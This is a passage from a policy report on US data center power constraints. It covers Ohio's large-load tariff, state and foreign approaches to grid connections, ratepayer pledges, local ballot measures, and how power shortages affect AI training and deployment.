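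Dozens of states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax. At a 6% rate, the exemption saves $1.8 billion on $30 billion of chips. That could sway a developer choosing between two states that can supply power equally soon, though by Dylan Patel's figures a 1 GW campus earns that much in about three weeks. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its exemption for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill.

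### What a large-load tariff requires

State regulators approve a utility's tariff, which is its schedule of prices and terms. If a utility builds a line for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for the line. A large-load tariff shifts that risk to the developer. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered one for AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus (PUCO, 2025).

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites and expansions of 25 MW or more. Contracts last for a ramp-up period of up to four years, plus another eight years. At an illustrative price of $10 a month per kilowatt of demand, a developer that signs up for 1 GW with a four-year ramp would pay $10 million a month in demand charges once it uses the full 1 GW.

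| Contract year | Capacity under contract | Minimum the developer pays for | Minimum annual payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 425 MW | $51 million |
| 2 | 650 MW | 553 MW | $66 million |
| 3 | 800 MW | 680 MW | $82 million |
| 4 | 900 MW | 765 MW | $92 million |
| 5–12 | 1,000 MW | 850 MW | $102 million |

From year 5, the campus pays for 850 MW even if it uses only 400 MW. Under the earlier tariff, the minimum was 65% of contracted capacity, according to the law firm Vorys.

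The minimum payments total $1.1 billion over 12 years. The developer must post half of that, about $550 million, as collateral, unless it has a strong credit rating and more than ten times that amount in cash. The largest technology companies could probably meet both conditions, but most new developers couldn't.

The developer can't end the contract before the end of year 9. If it leaves then, it must pay an exit fee of 36 months of minimum charges, or $306 million, the same amount it would pay by staying through year 12. It can reduce its costs by transferring up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, if AEP Ohio agrees that the transfer is feasible.

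The $102 million is only about 0.3% of a 1 GW campus's annual revenue, but the terms are much harder on a developer with no customer. The charges mainly pay for power lines, and Ohio customers buy their electricity separately, so the tariff doesn't ensure that anyone builds a power plant.

### What happened to Ohio's requests

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections in 2023 because the grid was short of capacity. It later said that developers had proposed more than 30 GW. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that after the utility's data center tariff took effect, the developers of 36 sites requested studies for 13 GW, and by February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW. The tariff had reduced proposed capacity by about 80% in under seven months.

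The effect on planning was smaller. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in court, says the 30 GW was never a planning forecast (Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). In September 2025, AEP (2025) told PJM to expect 11.1 GW from the sites that had requested studies. If PJM now plans for only the 5.6 GW from sites that signed, as AEP Ohio intends, the forecast falls by about half. The association wants independent checks and says AEP hasn't yet lowered its forecast.

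Even the shorter list is very large. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for another 12.2 GW under its old terms, bringing the total to almost 18 GW, compared with a recent combined peak demand of 8 to 10.5 GW from its customers. New Project Media gives 2030 as the latest opening date for the newly signed projects, while AEP told PJM that the new sites would start drawing power in 2031. The tariff sorted the requests quickly, but developers still have to wait years for power.

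The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff could drive data centers to other states. There is little sign of that so far. Howland's *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (2026) reports that AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of a 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio.

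That appears to be the SoftBank project described in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026). The project includes about 10.2 GW of gas plants, which would need turbines equal to half of GE Vernova's current annual output, so a signed contract doesn't mean the campus will open on time.

### How five states compare

The waits in the table, except Ohio's, are lead times that Song and colleagues collected. Most predate the decisions beside them, so the table doesn't show that one caused the other.

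| State | Main decision | Capacity affected | Wait for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Study fees and proof of site control, under Senate Bill 6 | Over 410 GW of requests | 2.5 years in Dallas |
| Ohio | Contracts of up to 12 years with high minimum payments | 5.6 GW signed | About 4–5 years from signing |
| Georgia | Approval of new power supply in December 2025 | About 10 GW | 5 years in Atlanta |
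| Virginia | 14-year contracts for new loads of 25 MW or more, from 2027 | All new sites of that size in Dominion's territory | 7 years |
| New York | Pause on permits for sites above 50 MW | About $10 billion of projects | Up to 12 months longer |

Texas gives local opponents fewer ways to stop a project because its counties have little power over zoning. In March 2026, Texas regulators proposed lower connection fees for large electricity users and minimum standards for deciding which sites to study first.

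Georgia's regulators approved new power supply ahead of demand, as France did in the 1970s. If the expected data centers aren't built, other customers could pay for plants they don't need. Voters had replaced two of the five regulators a month before the approval, after a campaign about power bills.

New York is the most restrictive of the five. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own instead. Her July order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year, and she wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for massive data centers, according to the WebWire press release *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The order spares projects that already have their permits (The Real Deal, *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center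 construction*, 2026).

Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives the cost of the halted projects but not their capacity. If a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $10 billion without chips and $40 billion with them, the moratorium affects between 0.25 and 1 GW. Even 1 GW is only 3% of the capacity Goldman Sachs expects to open nationwide in 2027.

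### The companies' pledge to pay for power

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers, pay for grid upgrades, and pay for the capacity reserved for them whether they use it or not. They also promised to hire locally and, where possible, offer their backup generators during shortages.

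The Ratepayer Protection Pledge isn't legally binding, although the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls it a guarantee that data centers won't raise household electricity costs. The law firm Perkins Coie says in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that the main ways to enforce the pledge are political pressure and damage to a company's reputation. The pledge also doesn't define "new power", so a company might count a plant already under construction as new.

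*Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed the pledge by late July. At the same time, the industry was opposing a California bill with the same aim. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had also opposed Ohio's tariff settlement. *Data Centers in Ohio* (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, 2026) says the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs to households.

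Congress may not add much to the pledge. A bill based on it would require state regulators only to consider a standard for large loads, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*. E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill* reports that the committee passed the bill 52–0. For now, the promises bind a company only where it signs a contract or a state writes similar terms into law or a tariff, as Ohio did.

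### Whether data centers have raised household bills

The effect of demand growth on electricity prices depends on the period and the region. A 2025 study by Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less from 2019 to 2024 in states where demand grew faster. When a grid has spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for lines that already exist.

That becomes less likely once the region has to build. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs, but that rapid growth could add $14–37 a month, after inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. Boak and Daly report that the consulting firm ICF expects bills to rise by 15–40% by 2030, though that estimate reflects rising electricity demand in general.

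The best evidence of an effect so far comes from PJM's December 2025 capacity auction, which cost $16.4 billion. The market monitor attributed 40% of that cost, about $6.5 billion, to data centers. If households pay 40% of that $6.5 billion, a household of 2.5 people would pay roughly $8 a month, starting in mid-2027. Critics in Ohio blame ambitious data center forecasts for higher bills there, according to Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*.

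Higher electric bills give voters a reason to oppose new data centers, and companies have offered little direct relief. Five of them gave $8.4 million to help AEP customers in Ohio with their bills, enough for about 21,000 people (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*).

### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centers outright and four that banned those using more than 25 MW.

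Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed data center development and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. But Mahoney overstates the other measures by calling them bans or halts. Several in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory, and a Wisconsin measure requires a public vote on developments costing more than $450 million.

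More votes are likely, although Ohio's courts have kept some measures off the ballot. The state's Supreme Court blocked one in Wilmington in September (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*). A month earlier, it had ordered the village of Ashville to send election officials the petitions for a vote (Kasler, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers*).

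None of these accounts gives the capacity affected, and a ban has no effect where nobody planned to build. McLaren reports that $64 billion of investment was halted nationwide in the third quarter, which is a better guide to the capacity affected. At $10–40 billion per gigawatt, that represents 1.6 to 6.4 GW, some of which may only be delayed.

### Whether blocked projects die or move

Well-funded projects often go ahead after a refusal. In August 2025, Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue, partly because of its water use. The developer kept the site, which is outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Four months later, state regulators approved a contract to supply the project with up to 286 MW of power.

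Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. It already had a campus in nearby Mount Pleasant, which approved 15 more of its data centers in January 2026. These are prominent cases, and smaller developers have fewer alternatives. In Ohio, developers requested studies for sites totaling 7.4 GW but hadn't signed agreements by February. Some of these projects may have moved to another state, and others may never have had a customer.

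Moving a project to another site also takes time. If the project needs a new grid connection, the developer has to repeat the load study and may then have to wait for another power line. A company that has already requested power at several sites loses less time.

Local refusals support the rules view for individual projects. Nationally, they seem to have removed little capacity so far, which fits the short-delay view better. That national assessment would change if Texas, Virginia or Georgia copied New York's pause, or if most of the projects blocked in 2026 still had no other site by the end of 2027.

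## How other countries compare with the United States

A company that can't get power or permission for a data center in one state can try another state or build abroad. Foreign projects also help test the view that rules set the pace of the buildout, because other countries connect data centers under very different laws.

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made the broadest comparison of construction times. They estimated how long a 100 MW AI data center takes from announcement to first operation by averaging the times for a site that starts on its own gas power and one that waits for grid power. In the United States, these take 18 and 30 months, so the average is 24. The estimates leave out early land permits and planning, and the researchers have only low to moderate confidence in their figures for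 other countries.

Song and colleagues report longer times because they count from the planning stage to the grid connection. In the table, figures in months come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and figures in years come from Song and colleagues. Capacity marked "all" covers every kind of data center.

| Place | Time to power | Who decides | Main new supply | Capacity built or under construction |
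|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 months; 2.5 years in Dallas, 7 in Virginia | Utilities, grid operators, states and counties | Solar, batteries and gas | About 22 GW of AI equipment |
| China | No comparable figure | National planners, provinces and state grid companies | Solar, wind and coal | Roughly 4 GW of AI equipment |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 22 months, before the Iran war | National leaders, through state utilities | Gas, nuclear and solar | 1 GW AI site under construction |
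| Saudi Arabia | No comparable figure | The state, through its own companies | Gas and solar | 0.47 GW (all) |
| Ireland | No figure, because of a pause on new projects | Energy regulator and grid operator | Wind and on-site generation | 1.26 GW in Dublin (all) |
| Netherlands | 10 years in Amsterdam | Grid operators, under national priorities | Wind and solar | 0.85 GW in Amsterdam (all) |
| France | About 24–36 months | National government and grid operator | Existing nuclear plants | Gigawatt-scale AI site planned |
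| Britain | 34 months; 7 years in London | Grid operator and local councils | Offshore wind | 1.29 GW in London (all) |
| Japan | 10 years in Tokyo | Regional utilities | Imported gas, solar and restarted reactors | 1.2 GW in Tokyo (all) |

These times are approximate. Song and colleagues give two years for Mumbai, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 39 months for a grid connection in India. Still, Dallas is faster than every European city in the table, and developers are planning accordingly. For every gigawatt already running in a city, they plan about 5.6 GW in Dallas, 1 GW in London and 0.3 GW in Amsterdam.

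### How China supplies its data centers

China's national government sets targets for electricity supply in its five-year plans, and provinces approve most power plants. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all the transmission network. They can plan a line together with the plants it will serve, and can build it before customers sign up because the state accepts low returns.

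Since 2022, China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program has steered data centers toward eight hubs. Four are in inland regions with plenty of land and power: Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Sending data across the country is much easier than building a power line of the same length. But most users live near the coast, so the inland hubs are best suited to work that can tolerate a delay, such as training. Officials can also misjudge demand, and some local governments promoted data centers that then had few customers.

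### Whether power decides the race with China

Epoch AI argues that China lacks enough good chips, and that unlimited power wouldn't change this. It is responding to the many people who think China will win the AI race by default because it builds power so much faster than the United States. Epoch AI finds this view in essays, podcasts and a November 2025 prediction by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that China would win. Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China at the time, so Huang had a commercial reason to stress China's strengths.

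The numbers support Epoch AI's claim. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China had 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, compared with about 75% for the United States. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw 30 GW. If China's share of that is also 14%, its AI equipment needs about 4 GW. The power plants China added in 2025 alone can supply about 160 GW at peak demand, nearly 40 times as much.

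Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system used more than twice as much power per computation as Nvidia's. But even if China's AI equipment drew three times as much power as estimated, or about 13 GW, it would need less than a tenth of the firm supply that China added in one year. Cheap, plentiful power lets China run inefficient chips that a US company short of power would replace, but China still has to make or buy them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production in 2026 will be only 1–2% of US production.

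Power would matter more if China could buy enough foreign chips. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, ended the presumption that the US would deny licenses to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The bureau now reviews each application. But Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by the spring. The Chinese government was also requiring companies to get approval to buy them. If both governments allowed large sales, China could power the chips as fast as they arrived, while some US buyers would still be waiting for grid power.

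Graylin, a former technology executive in China, also questions whether computing decides the race. Graylin estimated that the US lead in frontier models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, although China's AI buildout was a fraction of the size of the US buildout. Even if the true gap is several months larger, China has stayed much closer than its share of computing would suggest. The claim that power alone decides the race is therefore weak, because chips limit China more than electricity does and model quality depends on more than chips and electricity.

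### The Gulf before and after the Iran war

The UAE has the largest AI project in the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW site that will cost $30 billion and involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Builders have finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and are preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The first 200 MW is about a fifth of the capacity of the largest US site.

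Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, which helps explain the country's short construction times. The campus is due to use gas, nuclear and solar power. Abu Dhabi is also building a 5.2 GW solar farm with 19 GWh of batteries, designed to supply 1 GW around the clock. If it does, it will be strong evidence that solar power can run a gigawatt data center, at least in a desert.

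But the UAE's grid is small. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. To add that much in five years, the UAE would have to expand supply by about 4.6% a year for this project alone, faster than US capacity grew during the gas boom.

Saudi Arabia started later, and its data center capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). The state-backed company Humain plans 1.9 GW of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives a goal of 3 GW of data center capacity by 2030, a figure that may include power for cooling and other equipment.

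Construction is well short of those goals. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that by September the two companies had begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea. Another Humain contract grew from 50 MW to 250 MW in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026).

Money may limit Humain more than power does. In November, it signed $667 million in loans under a program that could lend up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, 250 MW would cost $7.5 billion. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, Humain's majority owner, has told its companies to rely less on the fund.

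The Iran war, which began in February 2026, made the location of data centers a much greater risk. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran then released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Sources told Reuters that the UAE will probably spread Stargate UAE's later phases across the country, and that officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). G42 says work on the campus is going as planned.

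Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but would require more substations, power lines and fiber links. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, insuring all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion. An AI company could afford this, but insurers have also reduced how much they will cover.

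The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz threatens construction in the UAE more directly than it threatens the country's fuel supply. The UAE burns gas from its own fields and gas piped from Qatar, so it doesn't ship that gas through the strait. But heavy equipment arrives by sea, and the war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled how the war could change the value of a 100 MW data center in the UAE. Before the war, it was worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. If the war delays construction by six months and raises building and insurance costs, that advantage disappears and the data center is worth 1.7% less than a U.S. one. If the delay lasts a year and costs rise further, it is worth 7.8% less. The researchers had little data on the war's effects.

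### Limits on new connections in Europe

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing, partly because grid connections are slow. In Ireland, which has a small grid, data centers' share of electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could raise it to 31% by 2034, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. In the United States, data centers used 4.7% of electricity in 2024.

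Ireland's regulator adopted a policy in December 2025 after years of restricting data center connections around Dublin. A new data center of about 10 MW or more must provide generation or storage equal to the most power it could draw from the grid, and must also develop additional renewable supply. A 100 MW site therefore has to pay for 100 MW of generation or storage as well as a grid connection. Ireland has a single national regulator, so it could impose a condition much like the one that FERC stopped PJM from imposing on its own.

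The Dutch grid operator, like Denmark's, has stopped accepting new applications from large loads, according to Song and colleagues. Since January 2026, Dutch rules have also given priority to uses such as housing, hospitals, schools and defense, so a data center that is ready to build and willing to pay can still end up behind them in the queue.

France exported about 89 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2024, an average surplus of 10 GW. Data centers couldn't count on all of that, because French demand peaks on cold evenings, when many homes use electric heating. The government has identified 12 data center sites where it has already dealt with land permits, and four more near power stations where it promises an almost immediate connection. This avoids much of the wait that, according to Works in Progress, delays US projects. But the largest French projects will at best match what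 US companies built years earlier.

EU institutions have moved more slowly. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for up to five "gigafactories," each with about 100,000 AI chips. A year later, it still hadn't issued the formal call for proposals, and nobody had started construction. OpenAI's Abilene campus received its first chips, also in June 2025, and was running about 100,000 by December.

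The Commission also proposed laws in December 2025 to speed up permits for power grids and has planned a separate act to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The European Parliament and national governments must approve such proposals, and countries must then write any directive into their own law, so they are unlikely to help a campus due before 2028.

### Britain's growth zones and reordered queue

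Britain's government has designated AI Growth Zones, where developers are supposed to get cheaper electricity, faster planning decisions and grid connections up to five years sooner. There is little evidence yet that the zones have sped up connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical wait for a grid connection at about three years in Scotland and five or more in much of the rest of the country, so choosing a Scottish site may save as much time as building in a zone.

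Britain's grid operator has made more progress with its queue. In 2025 it began to favor projects that are ready to build and fit a national plan. That December, it selected 283 GW of generation and storage to connect by 2035, out of a queue of more than 700 GW. But requests to connect from electricity users rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, largely because of data centers. The new total is more than twice Britain's peak demand, so the country still has much the same problem as Texas despite reforming the queue for power plants.

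Local opposition has a clear cause in West London, where data centers contributed to a shortage of grid capacity. According to Marciniak, some housing developers were warned from 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

### Canada, Japan and Malaysia

Canada has plenty of energy, but provinces ration it. Quebec's government decides which projects above 5 MW get power. Alberta limited new large loads to 1.2 GW in 2025, and Song and colleagues list its grid operator among those that have paused applications. Alberta lets a data center change its draw by only 10 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would take 100 minutes to go from zero to full power, and a training site whose demand swings suddenly would need large batteries.

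Japan still connects customers in the order they apply and penalizes those above 30 MW that fall behind their plans. US grid operators are abandoning a similar system, and Tokyo's ten-year wait suggests that such a system leads to long delays.

Malaysia's national utility, by contrast, offers data centers a fast track that aims to connect them to the grid in about a year, but data centers there now need US permission to import advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced this requirement in November for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers could divert chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

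### Whether delayed US projects can move abroad

A long enough delay would justify moving a project abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW US data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling electricity prices costs it $441 million. With that delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries they modeled, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that delay costs about three times as much per megawatt, mainly because they treat a year of computing as lost, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat it as postponed.

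But a company that moves abroad has to start again. If a Virginia campus is 18 months from getting power, a new site in the UAE that takes 22 months would open later, even if no war delayed it. Moving makes sense mainly for projects that face several more years of waiting, or for companies that already have a foreign site under way.

US export rules now allow such a move to many countries. Canada, Japan and most of Europe are not among the countries whose buyers need a license for advanced AI chips. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a group of favored trading partners, but only approved buyers there can get AI chips without a license (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Approved buyers include G42 and US companies such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).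 Other companies in the UAE, including subsidiaries of US AI companies, can apply for approval (Skadden, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026).

G42's exemption lasts only until 2027 unless the company changes its structure, and Hancock reports that it has held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. Saudi Arabia doesn't have the UAE's status, so its projects still depend on licenses. Even so, one US customer has reserved 50 MW of an 84 MW expansion by Humain, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

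The UAE agreement may also add to demand for power in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the UAE has promised to match its domestic AI investments with investments in US AI infrastructure. Expansion in Abu Dhabi could therefore help pay for more US data centers that need electricity.

Security is a stronger objection to training abroad than export law. A company that trains its best model abroad has to protect the model from spies and the building from attack, and a foreign government could restrict access during a dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn about Gulf governments' ties to China and their interest in using AI for surveillance. They recommend spreading data centers among democratic allies instead, but many of them take longer than Texas to connect a large site to the grid.

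The Gulf is also too small to replace the US buildout. If the UAE completed its full 5 GW campus and Humain reached 3 GW by 2030, their combined 8 GW would equal 11 to 15% of the 52 to 73 GW that new US data centers are expected to need. Much of the Gulf capacity would serve local customers. Gulf countries generated about 800 TWh of electricity in 2023, only a quarter more than Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use in 2030.

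The comparison supports the view that rules set the pace of the buildout, since Texas and the UAE connect large sites years sooner than places with slower procedures. However, Ireland and the Netherlands also lack grid capacity, which new rules can't quickly supply. Foreign sites could shorten the delay for a few companies but couldn't make up for a large US shortage by 2030. The best test will be whether Stargate UAE reaches its full 1 GW by the end of 2028, and whether a US company trains a leading model there or at another foreign site.

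## Whether power limits training or deployment, and what that does to timelines

A company that can't get all the power it wants has to choose between serving fewer customers, running fewer experiments and training a smaller model. The final training run behind a new model uses only a small part of a leading company's computing, so the company could protect it through a fairly severe shortage. Protecting research as a whole is harder, because research depends on customers for money and increasingly on AI models for labor.

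### How companies divide their computing

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and deployment in 2025. Epoch AI, using figures from The Information, estimates that Anthropic put about 60% of its computing spending that year into research and training ($4.1 billion) and the rest into serving customers ($2.7 billion).

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research computing went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released.

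| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because it falls to about 12% if a single family of video models is excluded. All three figures are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

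Training can use little electricity over a year and still need a very large site. If final runs still take about 10% of OpenAI's research computing, they take about 5% of its total computing. A single run that used a year's worth of that 5% in 100 days would occupy about 18% of the company's chips while it lasted.

These splits may already be out of date. Anthropic's annual revenue rate reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). In 2025, the company spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing for customers. At that ratio, $65 billion of revenue would require $39 billion of computing a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's total computing spending in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of close to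 $40 billion, so serving customers would use nearly all of it. Anthropic still does research, so it must now earn far more from each chip. Even so, its researchers have to compete with very profitable customers for the same machines.

A shortage might affect other users of AI chips first. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the global supply stopped growing, these three companies could in theory still expand three- to fivefold by outbidding everyone else. OpenAI's power capacity has tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and at that rate the three would use up the whole supply in a year to a year and a half. They have less room to expand than this suggests, because Google and Meta own many of the other chips and have AI labs of their own. Epoch AI thinks all five developers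 together probably used somewhat less than half of the total.

### Why one training run needs so much power in one place

During training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The groups combine their results before starting the next batch, usually within seconds. Chips on the same campus can do this over short, fast links, so companies have mostly put each large run at one site or a few neighboring ones.

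EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power needed for the largest training run from three trends. More computation raises that power, while more efficient hardware and longer runs lower it. A longer run needs less power because it spreads the same work over more days.

Growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

The computation used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The forecast assumes efficiency will improve 33–52% a year and training runs will lengthen 10–20% a year. Power then grows 2.9-fold a year at the low end of both ranges (4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10)) and 2.3-fold at the high end (4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20)), which is close to the historical rate of 2.2-fold.

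OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW. xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, at a site with a peak of about 150 MW. EPRI expects the largest training run to need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the power needs of AI supercomputers had doubled every year, a trend that would bring the largest to 9 GW in 2030.

The forecast estimates how much power developers will want if these trends continue, without a detailed assessment of whether utilities could supply it. A company can also adjust to a shortage, to some extent, by training for longer. With half the power it wanted, it could train for 200 days instead of 100 and finish a little over three months late. The actual setback would be larger, because the company would be committed to an older design while its researchers and competitors found better ones. For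 this reason, Epoch AI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than before.

### Spreading a run across many sites

A company could also divide a training run among sites that each have some spare power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10 GW example. Its summary mentions a dozen sites, but the detailed design uses 23, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of optical fiber connects them across the eastern United States.

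Every site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on part of each batch. To finish the run in 100 days, the sites must complete a batch about every five seconds. Epoch AI allows them a quarter of a second per batch to exchange results, which would add at most 5%, or five days, to the run. Signals take only 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the data takes most of the remaining time, even over links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

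The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding chips. Epoch AI also chose a difficult case, a run consisting entirely of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In newer methods, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Separate sites can generate those attempts with much less communication than pretraining requires.

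The engineering case is convincing, but the design would still face permitting and grid connection problems. A developer would need approvals in many places and permits to run fiber across several states. Epoch AI reports that connection requests above 200 MW have taken more than 55 months, and every site in its design is larger than that. Epoch AI also doubts that these particular gas plants have that much capacity to spare. A broken fiber link could interrupt the training run, and a future training method might need faster communication than the fiber allows.

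Companies already use smaller versions of this approach. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one developer trained across many sites. Google split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby data centers, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a large model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft plans to connect large AI data centers in different regions for training. According to Epoch AI, its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin were due to have the combined computing power of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips by mid-2026, compared with 1.1 million for Colossus 2, then expected to become the largest single site. A company that can link two sites can therefore match the computing power of the largest site without owning it.

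### How quickly the largest sites are growing

The two largest sites, New Carlisle (1,037 MW) and Colossus 2 (946 MW), could each supply roughly the low end of the power EPRI forecasts for a single training run in 2028, if one company used the whole site for it. But that may not happen because large sites often have several users. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

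The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the sites now under construction would not sustain that pace. Starting from New Carlisle's current 1,037 MW, the trend implies a site of about 3,600 MW by May 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest project Epoch AI tracks, is due to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean a doubling every 16 months.

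The record for computing power at a single site shows a similar slowdown. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI's June data show it doubling about every ten months between July 2026 and January 2028, from 1.1 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion.

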